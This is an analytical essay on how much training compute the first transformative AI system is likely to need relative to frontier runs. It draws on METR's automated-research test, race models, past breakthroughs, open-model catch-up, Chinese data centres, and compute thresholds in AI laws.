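METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. From interviews with two prolific contributors, it estimated that a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. It then gave several AI models the March 2026 record, a training time of about 86 seconds, and let them try to beat it. After more than $10,000 of spending, METR put their horizons between zero and $3,000, enough to pay a person for about 20 hours. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found only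 improvements that disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real progress, but it soon levelled off.

Once these models had run out of ideas they could find, more inference did little to make up for their limited ability. METR expects that better agents will eventually outperform people at every budget, at which point the horizon will no longer be defined. METR considers that automated AI research by many developers' definitions. The contest is a much smaller and tidier problem than a frontier developer's research, and stronger models have come out since.

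In most attempts, 70% to 90% of the cost came from experiments rather than from running the agents, partly because METR gave the agents constant access to more chips than they needed. Running an automated researcher may therefore take only a small part of the compute it uses, and the 10,000 workers in the earlier example would also need chips for their experiments.

Some developers already spend more per day on AI work than a person would cost. OpenAI's heaviest users of coding agents use more than $7,000 worth of tokens a day, according to The News International's *OpenAI reveals how much researchers spend on AI coding* (2026). At METR's rate of $150 an hour, that would buy about 47 hours of a person's time.

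People disagree about how long a stage that needs this much compute would last. One reader of the BlueDot estimates expected the first transformative system to need every available trick and all the compute its developer had. Another agreed, but thought the system would find ways to run on less compute within hours or days. A third doubted this, because a system that took a whole data centre to do the work of one brilliant researcher would not speed up research much. Epoch's 5- to 10-fold yearly fall in cost lies between these views. At that rate, a research staff that occupied 23% of the largest data centre when it first became possible would need 2% to 5% of the same site a year later.

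## The argument that the first systems will use near-frontier compute

Even a perfect estimate of the training requirement would leave the relative question open. The answer also depends on who meets the requirement first, and on how much of their compute they put into the run that does it. Cotra assumed that the first transformative model would come from about the largest run anyone could afford. The case for that assumption has four premises:

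1. Capability rises with effective compute.
2. Methods improve in many small steps.
3. Large developers learn of good methods soon enough to use them.
4. Large developers spend heavily on training when the returns are high.

If all four are true, the developer with the most compute also has the most effective compute. It reaches each new level of ability first, using a training run close to the largest anyone could do.

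### A race in effective compute

Suppose a system becomes transformative once its effective compute reaches some threshold. Each developer puts all its compute, C, into one run and uses methods of efficiency S, so its effective compute is C × S. The first developer to reach the threshold builds the first transformative system.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) analyses a version of this race in which developers invest dollars. Cheaper chips and better methods reduce the cost of reaching a given level of performance, so more developers can afford it, and they also raise the performance that a given budget buys. If every developer has access to the improvements, the largest investor gets each new capability first. Mid-sized companies and eventually individuals get it later, but by then the largest investor has more advanced capabilities.

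For example, suppose the leader can make a run of 10^28 FLOP and the threshold is 10^30 FLOP with current methods. If compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and the leader crosses the threshold after 1.7 years. A rival with a hundredth of the compute, the same methods and the same growth crosses after 3.4 years, when the leader has 100 times the effective compute needed.

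A rival with one-hundredth of the leader's compute would need methods 100 times as efficient to match the leader. If the efficiency of methods triples each year, the rival's methods would have to be about 4.2 years ahead.

| Rival's compute relative to the leader's | Efficiency advantage needed | Lead in methods at 3× a year | Lead in methods at 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 10× | 2.1 years | 1 year |
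| 1/100 | 100× | 4.2 years | 2 years |
| 1/1,000 | 1,000× | 6.3 years | 3 years |

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* compares the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, which gives some idea of how much developers' methods differ. Microsoft, the most efficient large developer by this measure, got about 61 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, while DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much. Training compute varied far more, with a model at the 95th percentile using 1,321 times as much as one at the 5th. Among the best-scoring models, compute accounted for 80% to 90% of performance.

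So even the largest advantage in methods would not quite have made up for having a hundredth of the compute. All the large developers were also more efficient than the small ones, which means a typical small rival starts behind on both C and S. But the data end before most reasoning models came out, and a test of broad knowledge probably favours big models.

DeepSeek, the obvious candidate for an efficient outsider, still had many chips by ordinary standards. In *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei accepts that its models came close to American frontier models in some respects, at lower cost. But RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) reports that the company had Asia's first cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100s, and that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, named the embargo on high-end chips as its main constraint.

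A single scale of effective compute works less well for narrow abilities. Pilz and colleagues mention AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It took about 10^20 FLOP to train, at most a thousandth of what GPT-3 took in the same year, and no model trained on general text prediction at that time could have done its job, however much compute it used. *Secret Sauce* also finds that models' efficiency varies more in mathematics than on MMLU-Pro. After adjusting for compute, developer and release period, a model at the 90th percentile was 186 times as efficient as one at the 10th in mathematics, and 41 times as efficient on MMLU-Pro. If automating AI research turns out to be a fairly narrow skill that a developer can train for directly, the amount of compute will matter less than the race model implies.

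### Christiano's case for small steps

The argument depends mostly on the premise that methods improve in small steps. The best-known defence of this premise is *Takeoff speeds*, by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018). He argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse version of any very powerful AI first, and that version would already be enormously valuable. If a project can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to raise half as much for an AI that could transform the world but not take it over.

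If this is right, a large and well-funded industry will already exist when AI nears the threshold, and it will have used up most of the easy ideas. Christiano later divided the view into two beliefs: that making something valuable generally takes a lot of work, and that more people do that work when the returns are larger. He accepts that individual projects often make sudden gains, and that a field can leap forward when a big laboratory takes over from a lone programmer, but he doesn't expect such leaps at the front of a field that already spends billions.

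Christiano was writing about how abruptly AI would change the world, so the claim about compute is an inference from his argument. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year, though he gave the abrupt alternative about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

Later forecasts often assume the premise. In his 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson assumes that capabilities improve continuously with research effort, which he lists as a limitation of the model, and that developers reach full automation by scaling up existing approaches. The simulations gave a 10% chance that AI would go from automating a fifth of cognitive tasks to automating all of them in under 0.8 years. Davidson himself put a 10% chance on this taking under 0.3 years, partly because the model leaves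 out some kinds of sudden progress.

The history of other technologies gives this argument some support. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* concludes that large jumps in an established trend are rare, though it excludes cases where people do something for the first time and progress starts from zero.

Yudkowsky has attacked the premise in two ways, only one of which bears on compute. The other is that smooth inputs can have abrupt results. In a nuclear pile, a chain reaction dies out if each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times the size of the last, and grows without limit if it is 1.001 times. That is a good objection to forecasts of gradual economic change, but it doesn't undermine the race model, because a sharp threshold doesn't change who has the most effective compute. As Yudkowsky himself says, an hour before the first pile went critical,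 the same people were building a pile that was almost critical.

His other argument is that evolution needed only a small change in design to get from an ape like a chimpanzee to a species that builds nuclear plants, so there must be small changes that greatly increase capability. In the race model, such a change would be a sudden jump in S. Christiano replies that evolution did not select chimpanzees for technological ability, and so left easy gains unused. Engineers trying to make AI useful would exploit such gains early. This seems right for gains that engineers can see in advance, but it is less reassuring if the decisive change looks useless until most of it is in place.

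The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that the industry would already have found a much better approach if one existed. *Foom and Doom 1* concedes that hugely profitable breakthroughs rarely go unnoticed for years, but lists a few that did, including Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. These cases are not very similar to AI, since nobody was spending billions of dollars a year on improving suitcases. On the other hand, most of the money in AI goes into variations on one design, so the industry could still have missed a better approach.

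### What a small outsider would need

Suppose methods can improve in a sudden jump, and the leader is a factor of 10 short of the threshold. A rival with equally good methods but a thousandth of the leader's compute is a factor of 10,000 short. To reach the threshold first, the rival needs a sudden 10,000-fold gain in efficiency, which is more than eight years of progress at threefold a year. The gain also has to come within about ten months, because at 15-fold growth a year the leader will have closed its own gap by then.

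For the smaller developer to be first, the leader must also not copy its method. The leader needs only a tenfold improvement, so even a poor imitation would be enough, and the full 10,000-fold gain would give it 1,000 times the effective compute it needs. Developers in between must not copy the method either, because they also need less than the full gain. One with a tenth of the leader's compute, for example, needs a 100-fold gain.

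Byrnes still considers it plausible that an outsider without near-frontier compute would build the first system. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) points out that people do far more tinkering on small clusters than on massive ones. If a startup or university group found an algorithm with a much better scaling law, it might try to reach human level on the hardware it had before adapting the algorithm to run on an enormous cluster and persuading someone to pay for that.

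A method with a better scaling law would help the outsider, but it would help the leader even more, because its advantage grows with compute. Other methods might help less in larger runs, or might not work across many chips at once. Suppose nobody could get such a method to run on more than 1,000 H100s. In 100 days, at 30% of their rated speed, these would perform about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a thousandth of what Colossus 2 could perform. The leader could use its other chips to try variations in parallel, but not to make any single run bigger. The first system would then have a tiny compute ratio, whoever built it. However, large developers have plenty of engineers to work on such a limit, and they might remove it before anyone crossed the threshold within it.

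### Secret methods

In the race model, everyone gets the same methods at the same time, which is no longer realistic. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. New methods now spread mainly when employees change companies, information leaks, or someone else has the same idea.

Most of this secrecy puts small developers at a disadvantage. Large companies hold most of the secrets because they can hire more of the best researchers, and some design their own chips. A small developer's own discovery puts it ahead only if it outweighs everything the developer doesn't know. Small rivals may learn little about how to build even a very successful product, because the public can use it without learning the secret method behind it.

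A secret could easily decide which large developer builds the first system. In late November 2026, Stargate Abilene had 69% of the capacity of Colossus 2, and New Carlisle had 55%. If each site were available for a single run, a developer using New Carlisle would need methods only 1.8 times as efficient to match one using Colossus 2. But a run that filled New Carlisle would have a compute ratio of 0.55, so the first system would still be near-frontier. The ratio would fall below 0.1 only if a much smaller developer kept the secret to itself, or if a large developer that had it used only a small part of its compute.

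Open models complicate this argument slightly. Pilz and colleagues point out that when a developer releases a model's parameters, others no longer have to pay for the training. A small group might turn such a model into a transformative system with very little compute of its own. The compute ratio would still include the original training, since that is part of what it took to produce the system, so the system might be near-frontier.

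### Compute that never reaches the largest run

Developers don't put all their compute into one run, because they also need it for customers and experiments. If the largest run gets a share u of the total, its effective compute is

u × C × S

If a leading developer uses 10% of its compute for its largest training run, a rival with a tenth of the compute, equally good methods and no customers to serve can match that run by devoting all its compute to one run.

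The natural reply is that leaders would concentrate their chips if something important were within reach. Raising the largest run's share from 10% to 50% for 100 days makes the run five times as large. Even if this stopped all research on better methods for those 100 days, developers would lose only a 1.35-fold improvement, assuming methods improve threefold a year. In Davidson's model too, if full automation turns out to need little compute, developers can quickly close much of the remaining gap in compute by giving the largest run a bigger fraction of the world's chips.

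But a company cares about more than effective compute. Chips used for training could instead earn money by serving customers, a larger model usually costs more to run for as long as it is in use, and a huge run with a flawed recipe is an expensive mistake. These considerations seem to matter a lot in practice. McCandlish's figure of less than 10^26 FLOP for most of 2026's Claude models implies a compute ratio of 0.04 or less, measured against 100 days on the largest data centre of late February. GPT-6 Astra's ratio is more than a third.

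Anthropic's record is probably the best evidence against the argument as it stands. The company had one of the largest supplies of compute in the world and good reason to compete, yet it advanced the frontier with runs that did not use near-frontier compute. No model so far has been transformative, and one could argue that developers will have more to gain from the first one that is. But a developer might not know in advance that its next run will produce that model.

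A leader might also decline to scale because of cost, safety or the law. If only one does so, the effect on the ratio is small, since the next developer has more than half as much compute. The effect can be much larger if all the leaders stop together, either by agreement or because they all think larger runs are no longer worthwhile. Suppose a full-scale run has half the compute it needs, and nobody attempts another for 18 months. If methods improve threefold a year, the compute needed falls 5.2-fold in that time, to 0.38 times that of the failed run. If frontier compute keeps growing fivefold a year, it becomes 11 times as large, so a medium-sized run could cross the threshold with a ratio of 0.03. If methods improved tenfold a year instead, the ratio would be below 0.006.

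This could happen without any one breakthrough, because many small improvements add up to a large one if developers wait long enough between their biggest runs. If gw is right that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining, such a wait is quite possible at one company. But several companies would have to wait at the same time to keep the first system's ratio low.

### A small run inside a large laboratory

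Researchers at large developers normally try a new method in a small run first. So even if the leading developer discovers the decisive method, has more compute than anyone else, and is willing to use all of it, it could still cross the threshold for transformative AI in a small test run.

Suppose a full-scale run with existing methods would fall short by a factor of 2, and researchers test a new method with 1% of frontier compute. The outcome depends on how much the method helps.

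| Gain from the new method | Effective compute of the test, relative to the threshold | Smallest compute ratio that would be enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.5% | 0.67 |
| 30× | 15% | 0.067 |
| 300× | 150% | 0.0067 |

With a threefold gain, only a near-frontier run would produce a transformative system. With a 30-fold gain, the test would fall short, but a run with 7% of frontier compute would be enough. The developer probably wouldn't stop at 7%, though, because the test result would give it strong reason to make a much bigger run. The first transformative system would then use far more compute than it needed. With a 300-fold gain, the test itself would produce the system, so the compute ratio would be 0.01 regardless of how much the developer was willing to spend.

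A test of this size is enough only if the gain is at least 200-fold. That is large, but far smaller than the 10,000-fold gain that the outsider with a thousandth of the leader's compute needed, and the leader doesn't have to keep the method secret. A low compute ratio is therefore more likely to come from a small team at a large company than from a small company. The argument gives good reason to expect a frontier developer to be first, but much weaker reason to expect the run to use near-frontier compute.

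The ratio also depends on what the team starts with. If the discovery is a better form of reinforcement learning, the team would most obviously test it on one of the company's existing models. As with o1, the extra training might take very little compute, but the system's training compute would include the existing model's pretraining, so its ratio would be at least as high as that model's. The ratio would be very low only if the new method replaced most of pretraining or worked on a model that was small to begin with.

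## How close to the frontier past breakthroughs were

Earlier breakthroughs offer a partial test of this argument, which nobody can yet check against a transformative system. If the race model is roughly right, the first systems to do something important should have come from the largest training runs of their day.

### Eight earlier systems

The table below compares the training compute of eight well-known systems with that of the largest known run at the time. The largest known run is the easiest benchmark to find, but it can make systems look closer to the frontier than they were, because developers could often have trained something larger.

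| System | Why it mattered | Training FLOP | Largest known run then (FLOP) | Ratio | Quality of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | Showed how well neural networks recognise images | 5 × 10^17 | about 4 × 10^17 | about 1 | Weak |
| Transformer (2017) | Design behind nearly all language models | at most 2.5 × 10^19 | over 10^23 | below 0.0003 | Upper limit |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Mastered Go without human games | about 2 × 10^23 | itself | 1 | Fair |
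| AlphaFold, first version (2020) | Predicted the shapes of proteins | 10^20 | about 2 × 10^23 | 0.0005 | Fair |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Did many language tasks from a few examples | 3 × 10^23 | itself | 1 | Good |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Led all language models for a year | 2.1 × 10^25 | itself | 1 | Fair |
| o1 (2024) | First reasoning model | 4 × 10^25 | about 4 × 10^25 | about 1 | Weak |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Open reasoning model close to o1 | 4 × 10^24 | about 4 × 10^25 | 0.1 | Good, but weak denominator |

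The figures for GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 come from Epoch AI. The o1 figure, from Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), is speculative and rests on the assumption that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o with little extra training. The denominator for o1 is the training compute of Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which had 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. AlphaGo Zero's figure follows from a comparison cited in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022), in which GPT-3, the largest run of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, the largest of 2017.

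The first two rows are rough calculations. AlexNet processed 1.2 million images 90 times, using about 4 billion operations per image each time. Its denominator is the middle of the range that Sevilla and colleagues give for record-setting systems between 2009 and 2016. The original Transformer trained for three and a half days on eight graphics chips, each capable of about 10^13 operations a second.

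Five of the eight systems used as much compute as the largest training run of their time, or close to it. DeepSeek-R1 only just counts as near-frontier, and the Transformer and AlphaFold used less than a thousandth of the largest run's compute.

The Transformer was a new method, which its inventors tested on translation, and AlphaFold did one narrow job. GPT-3 and GPT-4 were the most general and capable systems of their time, and both came from running a known method at a scale nobody had tried before. GPT-3 is itself a Transformer and took more than 10,000 times as much compute as the original, which came from a tiny run in 2017. The abilities that made the method famous appeared three years later, in the largest training run in the world at the time.

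AlexNet has a similar history. According to Sevilla and colleagues, researchers had been training networks of this type on graphics chips since at least 2006, and by 2010 had built networks about as deep as AlexNet.

A method that first appears in a small run gives a low compute ratio only if the small version is already good enough. In these cases the small version wasn't good enough, and somebody had to scale up the method first.

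### How the choice of cases changes the result

None of the Transformer, GPT-1, GPT-2 or AlphaFold was near the compute frontier. GPT-1 used about a ten-thousandth of AlphaGo Zero's compute, and GPT-2 about a two-hundredth.

GPT-2 counts against the claim that the most general system of a period is usually among the largest. It was arguably the most general language model of 2019, but the largest training runs at the time had been for systems that played Go. Epoch AI notes that AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero used over ten times as much compute as any earlier model, and that language models took two years to catch up. Excluding game-playing systems as a different kind of project would mean choosing the comparison group to suit the conclusion. If they are included, the pattern dates only from 2020, and the table's evidence for it is three systems from OpenAI, a company that had bet on scale.

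The databases also favour large systems. Epoch AI counts a model as notable if it cost more than a million dollars to develop, whatever it achieved. When Sevilla and colleagues fitted their trends, they left out five of their 123 systems for using unusually little compute. Systems like these often came from new areas, such as poker and hide-and-seek. Excluding them is reasonable in a study of how fast compute grows, but it removes the kind of case that might have a low ratio.

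Their data also cover only the final training run, although developers often train a system several times to find good settings. Including the earlier runs would raise the totals, but nobody knows whether it would raise them more for the small systems or the large ones.

### GPT-5 and the leading models of 2026

GPT-5 was the best model available when OpenAI released it in August 2025, but it probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. According to *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, or about 2 × 10^26 FLOP. GPT-5's ratio is about 0.3 against GPT-4.5 and 0.13 against Grok 4, the largest known training run at the time. It is only 0.05 against 100 days on the largest data centre of August 2025, which probably had about 250,000 H100-equivalents.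 The estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 could each be wrong by a factor of 30, so we can't be sure whether GPT-5's ratio was above or below 0.1.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the decrease to new techniques for training reasoning models, which improved performance roughly as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining would. A developer that had been spending $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training could now get the same performance by spending $20 million on pretraining and still $2 million on later training.

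OpenAI could in principle have applied the same techniques to GPT-4.5, but a smaller model was quicker to improve. Epoch AI thinks using them on GPT-4.5 would have taken too many experiments and too much new training data at a time when Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming.

GPT-4.5 was a near-frontier training run. *GPT 4.5* quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, explaining that no single cluster had enough compute for it, so the company had to train it across several. Smaller models still overtook it within months. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth was also a very large run, and it did not clearly beat its best competitors.

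GPT-5 is weaker evidence against the argument than it first appears, because its low compute figure covers only the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5. OpenAI may also have used a larger model to write some of GPT-5's training text. If that model was GPT-4.5, including the compute used to train it would raise GPT-5's total from 0.13 to about 0.5 times Grok 4's.

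The gap was also temporary. Epoch predicted in September 2025 that compute for the new kind of training would soon become too large a share of the total to keep growing so fast, and that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 Astra used more than four times as much compute as GPT-4.5.

But the temporary phase lasted a long time. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, while the compute used in the largest runs grew about fivefold a year. If one of those models had been transformative, its compute ratio would have been around 0.1 or lower. A change of method can evidently keep the best models well below the largest runs in compute for a year or more, even at companies that believe in scaling.

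Most training compute figures for 2026 are missing. Epoch AI's data include none for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.7, which were among the best models of the spring. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 were the top two models on Epoch AI's capability index. GPT-6.2 Astra belongs to the family with the largest known training run, but Fable 5.2 has no published figure. McCandlish said that most of the year's Claude models used less than 10^26 FLOP. If Fable 5.2 was one of them, it used at most about a tenth as much compute as GPT-6.2 Astra.

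### How fast others catch up

No model has kept a lead for long since GPT-4, which topped Epoch AI's index for about a year. The next longest lead, o1's, lasted just over three months. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, describes a cycle in which one company pulls ahead with an advance, and others work out what it did and catch up.

Advanced abilities soon reach ordinary computers too. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, o1 scored 75% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond in December 2024. By July 2025, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B, which is small enough to run on one card, scored 74%. Epoch warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real work may be longer.

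This lag measures when someone can run the model at home, which is much easier than training it. EXAONE's developer still needed a large cluster to train it. The finding therefore means that an ability is hard to contain once somebody has released a small model that has it, not that the first system with that ability could have been trained on one graphics card.

Better methods and cheaper chips cause this spread, which Pilz and colleagues call the "access effect". They call the matching gain to large developers the "performance effect". Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, but a developer with $1,000 to spend in 2021 could do much more with it than in 2017. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed for a fixed capability falls about sixfold a year.

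The leader's advantage shrinks if performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so extra compute gives the leader almost no advantage there. In direct competition, such as financial trading, even a slight lead can be very valuable. Automated research seems closer to trading, since a better researcher would presumably stay useful. Some of the dangerous uses of AI may be closer to digit recognition, because an attacker only needs a model that is good enough.

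Most of the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, now come from China. How far they trail the best closed models depends on the test.

| Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|
| Open-weight models on Epoch's general index, from January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Open-weight models on cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Open-weight models on furniture assembly, September 2026 | about 7 months |
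| Open-weight models on private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| Chinese models on Epoch's general index since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |

The first three results appear in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the fourth in *How far behind are open models?* and the last in data from Epoch AI. The lag is longer on private benchmarks, probably because followers can train on questions similar to those in public ones, which inflates their public scores. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out, and has grown since.

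A lag of a few months is still short for developers with so little compute. The Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, an eleventh of the estimate for GPT-5. It came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 150 for GPT-5. In the race model, with compute growing fivefold and methods improving threefold each year, a developer with an eleventh of the compute should reach the same level about 11 months later.

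Copying probably explains much of the difference. Epoch AI mentions a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months, working from limited public information. Distillation is even faster. Training a smaller model on about 4 billion tokens of DeepSeek-R1's output is enough to give it much of R1's ability, and the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude.

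Epoch concludes that distillation can reduce the compute a developer needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold, and that the other ways of catching up help developers with a lot of compute about as much as those with little. So a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute can stay close behind but probably won't overtake the leader without a large breakthrough in methods. Consistent with this, every model at the top of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has come from the United States. Short lags are therefore weak evidence that a small developer could build the first transformative system, though they suggest that the second and third might follow within a year.

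### Chinese hardware

The gap in hardware is wider than the gap in models. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study one of the largest AI data centres in China, which Huawei runs in Inner Mongolia. They estimated each building's power from the number and size of the cooling units on its roof, then used Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips would fill it. They estimated that the site would have about 113,000 working chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, or 5.5% using Epoch's higher estimate for late November.

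A training run that used all of Horinger would therefore not be near-frontier by the data-centre measure. But in 100 days the site could perform about 4 × 10^26 operations at 30% of its rated speed, or half that at 16-bit precision. Even the lower figure is twice McCandlish's limit for most of the 2026 Claude models. If the first transformative system needed no more compute than those models, Chinese developers would already have enough chips in one place to train it and would lack only the method.

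DeepSeek plans a data centre in Inner Mongolia with at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). But Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to stay far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia's lead over Huawei in the fast memory that AI chips need will shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, but that its lead in compute per gigabyte of memory will grow from nearly threefold to ninefold, which would offset much of Huawei's gain.

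### Laws that rely on compute thresholds

Several laws use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold for a "frontier model" at 10^26 operations, and apply their strictest requirements only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

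These thresholds are fixed amounts of compute, so they aren't explicitly based on the compute ratio. But the first transformative system will exceed them only if it takes a lot of compute in absolute terms, which means a fairly high ratio for a system that arrives soon. Relative to GPT-6 Astra, the European threshold is a ratio of about 0.01 and the American one is about 0.1.

Suppose the first transformative system appears in September 2027, when the largest run on trend would use 5 × 10^27 FLOP.

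| Compute ratio | Training FLOP | Above the EU threshold? | Above the American thresholds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.01 | 5 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 0.001 | 5 × 10^24 | No | No |

If the system appeared in 2030 instead, and the largest runs had kept growing fivefold a year, even a ratio of 0.001 would put it above every threshold. Many other models would also be above them, so regulators would have little reason to single it out.

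Better methods cause a separate problem because they reduce the compute needed for a given ability. If they reduce it threefold a year, an ability that first took 2 × 10^26 FLOP would fit under the American threshold within eight months. At Epoch AI's sixfold rate, it would do so in less than five months.

Some important models are already below the thresholds. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2.5 used less than 10^25 FLOP. If McCandlish's figure includes all the training that the American laws count, most of the Claude models released in 2026 are not "frontier models" under those laws, though some of them advanced the frontier. Lowering the threshold to 10^23 FLOP would cover them, along with every model the size of GPT-3.

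The laws have some protection against this. The European Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk even if it is below the threshold. California counts the compute used in a model's original training together with any later reinforcement learning, so a huge existing model would still be covered if it were improved with a new technique that needs little compute.

Rules that apply to whole companies would cover more of the remaining cases than rules that apply to individual models. If a small team at a leading developer built the first transformative system in a test run, the system's training compute might be far below any threshold, but the company would be easy to identify from its revenue, its stock of chips or its earlier models. None of these criteria would identify a small independent company.

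## The argument that a far smaller computer could be enough

The race model and the record of past breakthroughs both concern methods that improve with more compute. Some researchers expect transformative AI to come from a different kind of algorithm, much closer to whatever the brain does, that would reach human level on hardware almost anyone could buy. If they are right, the first transformative system could use less than a ten-thousandth of frontier compute.

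### Yudkowsky's home computer

Yudkowsky makes the most extreme claim of this kind. He told the AI researcher Richard Ngo that a superintelligence could probably get human-level intelligence to run at human speed on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. He also said he wouldn't be surprised if human programmers could eventually get it to run on a home computer from 1995. A home computer of that year performed very roughly 10^8 operations a second, a ten-millionth of Carlsmith's central figure for the brain.

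Yudkowsky offered almost no support for this. Byrnes, who quotes the exchange in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, knows of no written justification, although he shares much of Yudkowsky's outlook. He doubts the claim about the 286 because the chip can address only 16 megabytes of memory, which is probably too little to hold what a person knows. Another sceptic pointed out that handling live video takes at least a few operations per pixel, which is more than a 286 can manage.

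Even if Yudkowsky were right, we would learn little about how much compute the first system would need. He guessed that people might take a hundred or a thousand years to get close to the 1995 machine. An algorithm with that much room for improvement could easily run first on the largest cluster in the world.

### A brain on a gaming card

Byrnes makes a weaker claim and argues for it in detail. In January 2023 he gave a 75% chance that one gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card could run a human-level system at human speed. By "human-level" he means able to do original science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann.

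The brain is his existence proof. Some algorithm lets it do science, so a computer that could run that algorithm would have enough operations. To estimate how many that is, Byrnes adjusts Carlsmith's count of signals between neurons:

- Carlsmith's range was 10^13 to 10^15 signals through synapses per second. Byrnes lowers the top to 10^14, mainly because he thinks the brain has about 10^14 synapses and not 10^15.
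- He allows one operation per signal, the bottom of Carlsmith's range of 1 to 100.
- He then removes a factor of perhaps 100, because programmers could write the brain's algorithm directly, without simulating the neurons that carry it out.

These steps give about 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP/s. Byrnes rounds this up to 10^14, which he calls a very conservative upper bound. The RTX 4090 performs 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

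He admits that he has no real justification for the factor of 100, only analogies. A laptop can multiply two numbers in a few steps, but it would take far longer if it had to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator. A programmer who tried to reproduce a 1990 Nintendo console perfectly needed a processor with about 1,000 times the console's clock speed. Rougher imitations had run the same games on PCs only about eight times as fast as the console. In both cases, though, somebody already understood what the original machine was computing, and nobody yet understands what the brain is computing.

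A card also has to hold what the system knows. Byrnes reasons that at least a tenth of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, stores the kind of thing a language model also stores, such as vocabulary and celebrity gossip. He guesses that GPT-3 would compress to 100 gigabytes and contains 100 times as much of this material as any person. By that estimate, a tenth of the cortex holds 1 gigabyte and the whole cortex holds 10 gigabytes, or just under 100 billion bits. A person would store the same amount by adding 100 bits every second for 25 years.

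One commenter replied that this assumes the answer, because nobody knows whether a 2022 language model held everything that human-level language requires. In 2024 Byrnes raised his limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, a savant who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. He kept his 75%, saying he had already left room for such errors. But an RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, so at the new limit the system would need five cards. At one card's bandwidth, it could read its whole memory only about 10 times a second, down from 100 at the old limit.

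### Training it from scratch

The compute ratio depends on how much compute training takes, as well as how much running the system takes. Byrnes points out that a brain does only about 20 times as much computation in growing from a baby to a competent 20-year-old engineer as it then does in a year of work. On Karnofsky's assumptions, training the first human-level AI would take as much compute as running one copy for 300 million years, a ratio about seven orders of magnitude larger.

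Some people explain this by saying that the brain is a very large model that gets very little training, since Hoffmann's scaling law implies that it should learn for millions of years. Byrnes thinks there is some truth in this, but suspects that the brain mostly uses a different algorithm. If a machine could use that algorithm too, 20 years of learning at 10^14 FLOP/s would take about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3.

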